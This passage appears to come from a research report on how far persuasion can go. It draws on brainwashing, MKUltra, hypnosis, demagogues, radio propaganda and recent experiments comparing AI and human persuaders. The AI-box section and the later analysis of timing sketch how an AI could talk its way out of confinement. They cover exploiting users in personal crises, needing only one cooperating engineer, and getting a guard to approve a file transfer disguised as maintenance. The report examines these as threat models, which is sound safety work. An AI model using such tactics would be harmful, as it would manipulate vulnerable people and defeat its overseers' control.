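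The captors' words might have worked as well or better without force, because force gives people a reason to distrust whoever uses it. Prisoners who had seen Communist brutality usually believed nothing their captors said. A chatbot that someone chooses to talk to every evening has far less control over them than a jailer would, but the person starts with more goodwill towards it.

### What the CIA tried

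The confessions of prisoners in Communist countries frightened American officials, who began their own research. The CIA started MKUltra, its main programme for controlling human behaviour, in 1953. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) records a joint hearing on the programme with a Senate health subcommittee, held soon after the agency found seven boxes of papers listing 149 subprojects involving 80 institutions.

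At least 56 of these subprojects studied the effects of drugs or alcohol. Eight concerned hypnosis, four magicians' tricks, such as slipping someone a drug unnoticed, and 23 motivation, defectors, personality assessment and training. Others dealt with electric shock, lie detectors and extrasensory perception. Most of this work has little to do with persuasion. For example, if LSD had made people obedient, we would still have learned very little about what a conversation can do.

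The experiments were also badly run. Narcotics agents working for the CIA gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including in safe houses in New York and San Francisco. According to Senator Edward Kennedy, the people watching weren't qualified scientists and could seldom follow the subjects beyond the first few hours. In 1953, the army scientist Frank Olson fell to his death from a hotel window about a week after CIA officers secretly put LSD in his drink.

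John Gittinger, who had been a CIA psychologist for 26 years, testified that by the early 1960s he was satisfied that brainwashing by drugs or other mysterious means did not exist. He thought the Communists had relied on isolation, long stress and interrogation, and "could produce any change that way". His rejection of mysterious methods agrees with Schein, but his claim about "any change" is much too strong if it refers to lasting beliefs, because the Chinese applied these pressures and made few converts. Gittinger had been studying how interrogators got confessions, which people can make falsely without changing their beliefs.

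The hearing couldn't establish how well the CIA's methods had worked. The agency had destroyed most of the MKUltra files in 1973 on the orders of its director, Richard Helms. Some boxes survived because somebody had filed them under budget records, but they contain mostly payment records and receipts, with no general progress reports. There may never have been many such reports. In 1963, the agency's inspector general noted that the programme kept no records of how it planned and approved its tests.

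A simple calculation shows how much the missing files matter. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance that MKUltra found a reliable way to control people. If complete progress reports survived and showed no such discovery, they would be strong evidence against one. Say that complete reports would have hidden a real success only 5% of the time, while the surviving papers would have hidden it half the time:

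| Evidence that shows no success | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a method existed falls from 10% to |
|---|---|---|
| Complete progress reports | 1/20 | 0.6% |
| The surviving papers | 1/2 | 5% |

These numbers are only illustrative. The programme's budget gives another reason to doubt that it succeeded. The CIA cut the budget each year until the programme ended in the late 1960s, which would be surprising if it had produced a working method of mind control. The agency had other reasons to stop, though. Its inspector general had warned that the work was legally and ethically dangerous, and that the public would react badly if they learned of it.

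### Hypnosis and obedience

On standard tests of response to hypnosis, roughly one person in ten responds to nearly every suggestion, and a similar share responds to almost none. Those who respond strongly may see things that aren't there or forget the session. They often say they felt unable to resist, which seems to make hypnosis a promising way to control people.

Two early experiments seemed to show that hypnosis could make people risk harming themselves or others. Rowland in 1939 and Young in 1952 reported that most of the people they hypnotised would reach for a dangerous snake or throw acid at an assistant, while others, asked when awake, refused. But the experimenters had pressed the hypnotised people much harder, so hypnosis may not have caused the difference.

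Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated the procedure with better controls at the University of Sydney. They chose six students who could enter deep hypnosis and six who had shown no response to it in at least two long sessions. The second six had to pretend to be hypnotised, and the hypnotist didn't know who was pretending. He told each student to do three things:

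- pick up a venomous snake, although a sheet of invisible glass slid silently into place first
- take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, then plunge the hand into soapy water
- throw the acid in an assistant's face, after the experimenters had secretly swapped it for a harmless liquid

Two more groups of six were awake and knew it. The experimenter's manner suggested to one group that he expected them to obey, and to the other that he expected them to refuse.

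| Group of six | Reached for the snake | Took the coin from the acid | Threw the "acid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pretending to be hypnotised | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Awake, experimenter expected obedience | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Awake, experimenter expected refusal | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The sixth hypnotised student became upset at the sight of a harmless lizard and never reached the dangerous tasks, so every hypnotised student who reached those tasks did them. The people pretending to be hypnotised did the same, so hypnosis isn't needed to explain the result. Orne and Evans also asked some colleagues to do the tasks. All of them refused, even to take the coin from the acid, but they weren't taking part in an experiment.

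Afterwards, nearly all the students who had obeyed said they had felt safe. They assumed that responsible scientists would have taken precautions, and some thought someone had removed the snake's venom or that the assistant would duck. These beliefs were reasonable and largely correct, so a student could reach for the snake without being willing to risk death.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of hypnosis. The hypnotised students said they felt more passive and less worried about the consequences than when they repeated the tasks awake, and groups of six are too small to reveal a modest difference. Orne and Evans say their results can't settle whether hypnosis can make people do wrong. They suspect that no laboratory experiment could, because participants will always assume that somebody is protecting them. In *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* (1962), Orne had already found the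 reports from experiments and criminal cases contradictory.

Hypnosis therefore provides no good evidence for anything close to arbitrary control, the top of the scale of persuasive ability. But people complied with ordinary requests to a surprising degree. Orne remarks that an acquaintance who has agreed to take part in an experiment and is then told to do ten push-ups will typically reply "Where?" In another of his informal tests, people added up rows of random numbers, tore each finished page into at least 32 pieces, and carried on until the experimenters lost patience.

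A persuader could exploit this without unusual skill by making a request seem to come from a legitimate authority. For example, an employee may switch off an alarm if a message appears to come from the safety team and says that a backup is running. The students were safe because the experimenters really had put up a glass screen, but the employee might trust the message just as naturally when there is no backup.

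### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom Caplan was answering, tried to test whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. In his AI-box games, which began in 2002, one person plays an AI that can only send text, and another plays a guard who decides whether to release it. The guard has to keep talking for an agreed time, usually at least two hours, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The person playing the AI may not offer the guard real money or any other reward outside the game.

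By his own account, Yudkowsky played the AI five times. He won the first two games. In three more, the guards put up thousands of dollars of their own money, and he won one and lost two. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders know only who won.

Three wins in five is striking, since the guards only had to keep saying no. But with so few games, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The guards were also volunteers interested enough in the question to play, and may have been unusually willing to follow an abstract argument to an uncomfortable conclusion.

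The bigger problem is that everybody knew no real AI would escape. A guard who gave in lost some pride and perhaps some money, but put nobody in danger. The winning argument might even have been about the game itself, such as that a win would make other people take AI risk more seriously, which would be useless to a real AI. Without transcripts, nobody can rule this out or learn which arguments worked.

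If the reports are honest, some people who expected to hold out against a human opponent for two hours of text failed to do so. The games are therefore still good evidence against the extreme claim that everyone who expects to hold out will, but they are very weak evidence of how often a real guard would fail.

Sceptics reply that real prisons hold articulate people who badly want to leave, have years to talk to their guards, and almost never talk their way out. This is a much larger test than five games, with real consequences for the guards. In 2015, however, a prison employee in New York State smuggled tools to two murderers she had grown close to, and they escaped.

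Prisons are good evidence that ordinary human persuasion can be contained, but part of their success comes from how they are run. Guards know what prisoners want and can walk away from a conversation, and most can't release anyone on their own authority. If a very persuasive prisoner could win over one guard in 20, and opening the gate took two guards who decide independently, his chance with any given pair would be one in 400. An AI company can also require two people to approve an action, but this gives little protection if a single engineer can copy the system's files, or if the AI can try thousands of employees.

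### A low ceiling or crude methods

This history can be read as evidence that the ceiling on persuasion is low. The Chinese captors had nearly complete control over their prisoners but made few lasting converts, and neither drugs nor hypnosis has proved a reliable way to control people. If captors with years to work couldn't change most prisoners' deepest loyalties, a chatbot that people can switch off seems unlikely to do so in a few hours.

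The other reading is that the persuaders were bad at persuasion. The lecturers in Korea didn't know whether Americans owned cars, and the CIA seldom checked on its subjects the next day. Nobody tested thousands of messages and kept the ones that worked. Schein reports that almost all the successful reform of Western prisoners took place in the Peking prison, and suggests that its more skilled and motivated staff were part of the reason. If so, the less skilled staff elsewhere had not reached the upper limit of persuasion.

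The evidence from the Peking prison only partly supports the second reading. Even there, Schein thought that a prisoner had to be predisposed to change, and greater skill produced only a handful of converts. An AI might convert more people by finding the most receptive among millions, but that would not make it more persuasive to a typical listener.

The low-ceiling reading seems more likely to be right for lasting changes to deep beliefs against a person's will. The evidence is much less reassuring about single actions. Prisoners signed petitions that seemed trivial, and students put their hands in acid because they trusted the people in charge. The persuaders did not have to change anyone's values. A guard who would never knowingly release a dangerous AI might still approve a file transfer that looked like routine maintenance.

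## Tests from demagogues and propaganda

Demagogues spoke to millions of people who were free to stay at home, whereas the captors and hypnotists worked on a few at a time. Some demagogues seem to have been extraordinarily persuasive. Hitler's party went from less than 3% of the vote in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932. Sceptics reply that many agitators offered Germans similar messages, that the Depression made one of these agitators popular, and that people later attributed his success to his voice. They also point out that famous politicians rarely repeat their rise in a different political setting, whereas a great chess player can beat all sorts of opponents.

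A demagogue's success can depend on both skill as a speaker and favorable conditions. Suppose a voter will vote for a radical party only if they are at least 50% sure that the old parties have failed, and a good speech has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the voter starts at 30%, the speech raises this to 39%, which is not enough to win the vote. If unemployment has already brought the voter to 42%, the same speech raises it to 52% and wins a vote that a dull speech would not have won.

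Researchers can study a speaker's influence by following one speaker through changing conditions, comparing places the speaker reached with similar places the speaker didn't, or looking at what happens when a leader dies unexpectedly. They use these indirect methods because they can't rerun an event like Germany's 1932 elections with a different speaker.

Hitler's career is a rough version of the first test. Bavaria lifted its two-year ban on his public speaking in March 1927, and his party still did badly in the May 1928 election. He was presumably about as gifted a speaker then as in 1932. Between 1928 and 1932 the Depression arrived, but he also spoke far more often and his party grew, so his career alone can't show which change mattered most.

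### Hitler's speeches

Selb and Munzert (2018) used the second test in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*. They collected data on 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. If speeches ever win elections, these should have, because Hitler campaigned much harder than his rivals and used loudspeakers and, from 1932, an aeroplane.

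Hitler favoured populous areas, where the Nazis tended to do worse, so simply comparing the places he visited with the rest of Germany would mislead. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties and cities before each election, using the size of the electorate, earlier results, party membership, the distance to an airfield, his earlier visits and Joseph Goebbels's speeches, among other things. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each. If, for example, it rose from 3% to 16% in the visited county and from 3% to 15.5% in the other, the estimated effect of the visit would be half a point, even though the party gained more than 12 points in both.

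Most of the estimates were within one percentage point of zero, and few were statistically significant. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its greatest gains, the estimated effect was negative. Places with several speeches didn't differ systematically from places with one, nor did places with large crowds differ from places with small ones. Crowds ranged from 400 people to about 100,000. Even if visits had added a full percentage point in every county, they would account for only about a thirtieth of the party's rise from 1928 to July 1932.

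One of the clearest effects was lower turnout. In 1930, turnout near Hitler's speeches was an estimated 2.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, based on how turnout had changed since 1928 in similar places he didn't visit. This seems to have hurt the Communists and left the Nazi vote unchanged. Selb and Munzert suggest that Nazi violence around the speeches frightened opponents into staying home, which would be force rather than persuasion.

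The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Paul von Hindenburg, the incumbent, had won 49.5% in the first round to Hitler's 30.1%. Hindenburg limited the second campaign to six days by emergency decree and made no appearances himself. Hitler flew around the country and spoke 21 times. He lost, but the speeches gained him one or two percentage points in nearby areas, according to *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, a Hertie School press release about the research.

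This result could mean that speeches work when nobody answers them, or that their effect fades within days and the other elections came too late to show it. Selb and Munzert tested the second explanation by counting only speeches from the last few weeks before each election, but the results were inconclusive. The effect could also be due to chance. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 23%.

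### What a comparison of places can miss

Newspaper coverage of Hitler's speeches could also have won votes in places he never visited. Comparing the places he visited with the places he didn't would then miss most of the speeches' effect. If a speech added 3 points where he gave it and 2.5 points everywhere else, the comparison would show an effect of half a point.

Selb and Munzert left out unvisited places close to a speech for this reason, but leaving them out can't correct for coverage that reached the whole country. They think such coverage mattered little before 1933 because the Nazis had limited access to the public media, which were mostly hostile to them, the party's national newspaper sold few copies, and most German newspapers were local. These are good reasons to expect a small national effect, though a hostile report can still carry a speaker's message to people who like it.

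The comparison also measures only what a visit added to a campaign already running everywhere. Hitler may have helped his party by raising money, attracting members or holding it together, and a duller leader might have hurt it far more than a cancelled speech. Police reported that fewer people came to Nazi meetings while most German states banned him from speaking. This is weak evidence of his importance, because the party was also recovering from a failed coup and the economy was improving.

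Ordinary local meetings may have done more to win votes for the Nazis than Hitler's speeches. Selb and Munzert describe a study by Dieter Ohr of communities in Hesse, none of which Hitler visited in the period. The Nazi vote grew more in communities with more party events, but parties also tend to hold more events where they are already gaining support.

### Who controlled the radio, and who was ready to listen

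Radio could reach people who would never have gone to a rally. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to it. While the democratic government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with better access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and his party took over the broadcasts, the effect had reversed by the March election.

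Radio thus helped whoever controlled it, and Hitler's talent can't explain the change, since he had been just as good a speaker in December. The first effect looks like persuasion, but the second is harder to classify because listeners also learned from the broadcasts who now held power, at a time when the new government was arresting its opponents.

Once the Nazis were firmly in power, their broadcasts also encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda worked best where antisemitism had a long history and backfired where it had historically been weak. Hitler's apparent influence led the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Europe, to survey voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential campaign. He was surprised to find a similar pattern there, with the campaign mostly activating opinions people were already inclined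 to hold.

Economic hardship and social ties helped decide which Germans were receptive to the Nazis. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (Gary King and colleagues, 2008) found that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis gained more among people who had work but were struggling, such as small shopkeepers. *Bowling for Fascism* (Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2017) found that Nazi membership grew faster in towns with more clubs and associations, such as choirs and bowling clubs. Members could recruit people who already knew and trusted them.

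These findings support the sceptics, but they don't show that any competent agitator could have replaced Hitler. Hardship created a large group of dissatisfied voters, but someone still had to win them away from other parties.

### Father Coughlin

The United States also had mass unemployment in the 1930s. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, broadcast to about 30 million people a week when radio was new and had few speakers like him. He supported President Franklin D. Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 was calling him a liar controlled by bankers and communists.

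*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) estimates how much Coughlin's broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's vote. Hills block radio signals, so two otherwise similar counties at the same distance from a transmitter can receive the same programme with very different clarity. Where Coughlin's signal was stronger by one standard deviation, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about 2.4 percentage points lower. Signals from other national stations had no such effect, so listening to the radio doesn't in itself explain the result.

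In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang puts Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%. An earlier study put the rate for Fox News at about 11%, and studies of news media typically find rates between 6% and 20%. Across the whole country, Coughlin's rate implies a large but not decisive effect. If a quarter of voters listened to him, and 28% of the listeners who would have voted for Roosevelt abandoned him, Roosevelt lost 7% of his votes. Roosevelt won about 61% of the national vote, so he would have won about 66% without Coughlin's attacks. The candidate of Coughlin's new party got only about 2%. Coughlin was apparently much better at turning people against a politician than at winning votes for his own candidate.

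This is the clearest measure of persuasion among these cases because Americans voted in secret and Coughlin could not reward or punish them. His effect was larger among Catholics and smaller in counties where more people could read, which suggests that trust in the source and listeners' other knowledge both mattered.

Coordination may have played a larger part in another result. Cities with one standard deviation more exposure to his broadcasts in the late 1930s were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Unlike turning against a president, forming a branch requires several people who know that others nearby agree with them.

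Wang credits both Coughlin and his circumstances. Coughlin had a famously attractive voice, and he offered simple solutions to people who were desperate to understand the Depression. The estimate can't separate the voice from the message, because every station carried both. In a better test, another priest would have read the same scripts on some stations.

Coughlin lost his audience when broadcasters adopted a rule in 1939 that made stations unwilling to sell him airtime, but his influence lasted. In the 1940 and 1944 elections, Roosevelt still did about 3 points worse where Coughlin's signal had been one standard deviation stronger.

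### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of at least 500,000 Tutsis. RTLM, a popular radio station close to the new government, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (*Propaganda and Conflict*, 2014) compared villages where Rwanda's hills made reception of RTLM better or worse, and measured participation in the killing by the number of people later prosecuted in each village. One standard deviation more coverage was associated with 12% to 13% more participation. Another radio station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

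From these results, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to the station. The station's influence was much larger on organised militias than on other people (the figures for individual violence, and both percentages, follow by arithmetic from the published ones):

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
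| Individual | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |

Only about 6,000 of the 22,000 militia members joined because their own village could receive the station, while the other 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages could. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited other men face to face.

Much of the station's effect probably came from giving people permission. It made clear that the government wanted them to kill Tutsis and take their property, and would not punish them for it. This removed a reason to hold back for anyone already willing to kill or loot. The promise was true, but it would have been empty coming from a station without government backing, so part of the effect came from state power rather than from what the station said.

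The spread between villages suggests *coordination*, in which people act because they expect others to act. Suppose each of 100 men will join an attack only if he expects at least 50 others to join. Appealing to each man privately can fail even if all 100 are willing, because none of them knows that the others are willing. A broadcast can overcome this problem because each man knows that the others heard it too.

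The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, argues that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post about an early draft of the research, points out that a comparison of villages can't disprove this. All the villages were in a country at war whose government was organising mass murder. The estimate covers only what the station added under those conditions, not what it could have done in a peaceful country.

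A map of radio coverage shows where people could hear the station, but not who listened. Prosecutions are an imperfect count of killers, because some villages may have accused a larger share of the guilty, or more innocent people, than others. The other station had no effect, which makes it less likely that villages with good reception prosecuted more people even without having more killers.

### Evidence that individual leaders matter

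Some leaders change history, and unexpected deaths can be used to measure their effect. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such a death has little to do with the economy, so a change in economic growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, mainly in countries where the leader had few constraints on their power.

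This is good evidence that circumstances don't decide everything, but weak evidence about persuasion, because an autocrat can ruin an economy by giving orders. If Hitler had died in 1930, the century might have gone differently even if his speeches won few votes, since another leader could have made very different decisions in office.

*Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building*, Lydia Assouad's study of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, is closer to a test of persuasion. Like Selb and Munzert, Assouad compared places a leader visited with places he didn't. After Atatürk's visits, parents became more likely to give their children names from the new "pure" Turkish the state was promoting. Nobody had to choose such a name, so the visits seem to have changed what people wanted, or at least how they wished to appear.

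Atatürk was already president and a war hero when he made these visits, and his party could follow them up through local officials and notables. Hitler had none of these advantages before 1933. The two results are compatible if a leader's visit has more effect on people who already respect the leader or expect something from the state. Neither study can show how well an equally eloquent stranger would have done.

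### A persuader who can't choose the moment

An AI system can't cause a depression to make people receptive. If it tried to build a radical movement in a calm and prosperous country, better speeches probably wouldn't help it much. Hitler's poor result in the 1928 election suggests that even a gifted speaker may achieve little in such conditions.

But people also have private crises. A system that talks with everyone separately can wait for a listener to lose a job, fall ill or get divorced, while a speaker at a rally can't time the speech to each listener. Suppose 1% of people, chosen independently each month, enter such a period. An assistant with ten million regular users would then have 100,000 users entering one each month. Over a year it would reach about 11% of its users at a receptive time. If it did as well as Coughlin and persuaded 28% of them, it would win over about 3% of all users.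 That could decide a close election but would not create a mass movement. A persuader who needs the help of only one engineer could gain much more from good timing.

Private conversations also have no opponent to rebut the speaker. Hitler's only clear success with voters came when his rival stayed silent. An AI could similarly argue its case to each person without anyone else hearing it. This advantage would shrink if listeners also consulted friends, newspapers or a rival system.

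People are harder to coordinate through private messages. A listener who gets a personal message doesn't know what others have been told, and an AI's claim that thousands of people are about to act gives the listener little reason to join them unless the listener can check it. An AI could put its listeners in touch with one another, or win over a few people whom others already follow, as RTLM seems to have done. Either method would make its campaign easier to notice.

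The persuaders in these cases had more influence when they controlled a trusted channel with little competition. An AI assistant that millions of people consult every day would start with some of this advantage. Its position would be closer to Coughlin's in 1936 than to Hitler's in 1928, even if it were no more eloquent than either man.

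## Experiments that set AI persuaders against people

In an experiment, unlike in the historical comparisons, researchers can give two persuaders the same topic, the same amount of time and the same kind of listener, and randomly assign who talks to whom.

For several years, experiments like this did not clearly show whether AI or people were more persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found the two about equally persuasive on average. According to Tadepalli's summary of their meta-analysis, the results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Larger models seemed unlikely to change this much, since Hackenburg and others found diminishing returns to model size in a study of single political messages, published in *PNAS* in 2025.

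### What conversation adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on a much larger scale, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

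Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by one of the same models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than its message did, and one with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. These are gains of 41% and 52%, so the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10.

Model size mattered in conversation too, but not very much. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that pattern held, a gain of 10 points would take about two million times as much. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

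The models' instructions also made a difference. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that psychologists had recommended did worse than that plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

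Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4 points on average. But the models had at most the listener's initial opinion, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and party, so we can't infer how much tailoring would help an assistant with access to years of someone's messages.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A persuader who had to check every fact could not have used all of those claims, so part of the gain does not show how persuasive honest argument can be.

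### The contest with experts

The earlier experiments did not show whether AI could beat someone good at persuasion. For the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues chose strong human opponents and paid them to win. These four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. A listener typed back and forth with a persuader for up to ten turns and was not told whether it was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All were instructed to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

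The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament that started with 1,154 people, competitive debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions by vote. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

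| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; about £8 more per conversation; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; about £8.50 more per conversation; 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
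| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour; about £10 more per conversation; 8 hours' coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every group except the survey workers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. (The leads come from all three experiments combined, except for the coached debaters, whose lead comes from their own experiment. On the same basis, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

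AI also did better on a measure closer to the persuasion rate. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with people, depending on the human group. Some listeners might have changed sides without any persuasion, so these figures overstate the effect of both AI and human persuaders.

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain in persuasion was only 1.0 point, too small to rule out chance.

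The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The canvassers had an advantage because their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They and the AI tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking with a canvasser and about 21p more after talking with Claude Opus 4.6. AI's advantage therefore extends beyond questionnaire answers. Linch objects that fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations, and the researchers also call the decision low-stakes. People may give away an unexpected pound much more easily than £20 a month.

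### Why the AI won

The most informative result came from limiting how fast the AI replied and how much it wrote. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as the debaters did, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The estimate rules out a remaining lead of more than about 1.6 points.

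The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they learned about 12 points less. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much. This suggests that listeners noticed the loss of information more than any loss of warmth.

The researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its *claim density*. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variance in average persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

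The 89% figure describes averages for whole groups, which hide most of the differences between listeners, so it doesn't mean that claim density explains 89% of the variation in whether individuals change their minds. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims by itself. Slowing the AI changed its speed, the length of its messages and the number of facts in them together, and long messages that arrive instantly may leave listeners less time to think of objections.

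The debaters don't fit the pattern very well either, perhaps because a skilled person persuades more with each fact. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. They therefore matched the slower AI's persuasiveness with fewer than half as many claims. When the analysis included the slower AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same claim density, a difference just short of statistical significance.

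### Whether a logarithm is a ceiling

In a logarithmic relation, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. The relation has no maximum, so persuasion doesn't plateau, but further gains soon require a very large number of additional claims.

We can estimate the cost roughly. Going from the slower AI's 12 claims to the normal AI's 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 per doubling. The gap between the coached debaters and the normal AI gives only about 1.4 per doubling. Taking 2 points as a compromise, and a shift of 14 points at 37 claims, the formula for n claims is:

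shift = 14 + 2 × log₂(n / 37)

By this formula, the second claim in a conversation adds 2 points and the 37th adds about 0.08. The AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, or about 52 per claim, so we can also work out how long a listener would need to read it all at 240 words a minute:

| Claims | Predicted shift | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 14 points | 8 minutes |
| 74 | 16 points | 16 minutes |
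| 300 | 20 points | about an hour |
| 9,500 | 30 points | 34 hours |

The lower rows go far beyond anything the experiments tested, and a real listener would stop reading or forget most of the text. The formula has no upper limit, but in practice the listener's time sets one. When a persuader wins by writing more, reading already takes up more than half of a 14-minute conversation, so making the AI write faster can't help much more.

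This limit applies only to persuading people by adding more claims of the same quality. Whether a better persuader could get around it depends on why the number of claims matters, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. If so, a persuader who could identify that argument in advance would need only a few sentences, and the limit would depend on how convincing the best argument is. The small gain from personalisation in 2025 suggests that that year's models couldn't identify it from a few background facts.

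Listeners may instead treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. That would make sense when facts took effort to collect, but an AI can produce 37 claims for almost any position. Listeners who learned this would discount long lists, just as employers came to discount well-tailored applications, and AI's advantage would shrink. Or each claim may add a little, in which case the 37th should add nearly as much as the second, unless later claims repeat earlier ones or listeners stop paying attention.

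### Whether volume counts as skill

In this report, "superhuman" describes a persuader's performance at a stated task with stated resources. The AI is superhuman when both sides get 14 minutes of a listener's time, but it only matches coached champions when word count and writing time are equal.

The equal-time contest seems the better guide to what AI will do in the world, because nobody will make a chatbot wait 92 seconds before it answers. Speed can make a system superhuman even when its methods are ordinary, as with a calculator, which does arithmetic in ways a patient person could follow.

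The equal-words contest is a better guide to the limit of persuasion. The experiments give little sign that AI has discovered arguments or techniques that no person knows, which would have suggested that human skill was far below the limit. The normal AI wrote about seven times as many words as the coached debaters and moved listeners by 4 points more. Per 100 words, the debaters moved listeners by about 3.5 points and the AI by about 0.7, but this measure favours whoever writes less, because the first words in a conversation probably persuade more than later ones.

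The rules also widened the gap in speed, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office with a library of checked answers, or several people sharing one conversation, could come much closer to the AI's output, but the experiments didn't test such a team.

AI's lead in the donation contest is harder to explain by volume. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, yet that lead was very large. They didn't test a slower AI in that experiment, so the result could mean that AI is better at judging what makes people give, or just that it had room to describe more of what the money would buy.

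### How long the effect lasts

A large shift matters less if it disappears by the next election. In 2025, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after they had talked:

| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift five to ten months later |
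|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |

AI's lead therefore fell to 1.5 points. After four and a half months, people received another £1 and decided again about donating. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations.

The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, as the 2025 figures would suggest, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. The lasting effect makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for most of a year.

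Regular conversations could make up for the decay. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 13 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift would level off at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. Later conversations might add less if the listener has already heard the best arguments, or more if the listener has come to trust the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions still to study.

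### Why the world looks different from the laboratory

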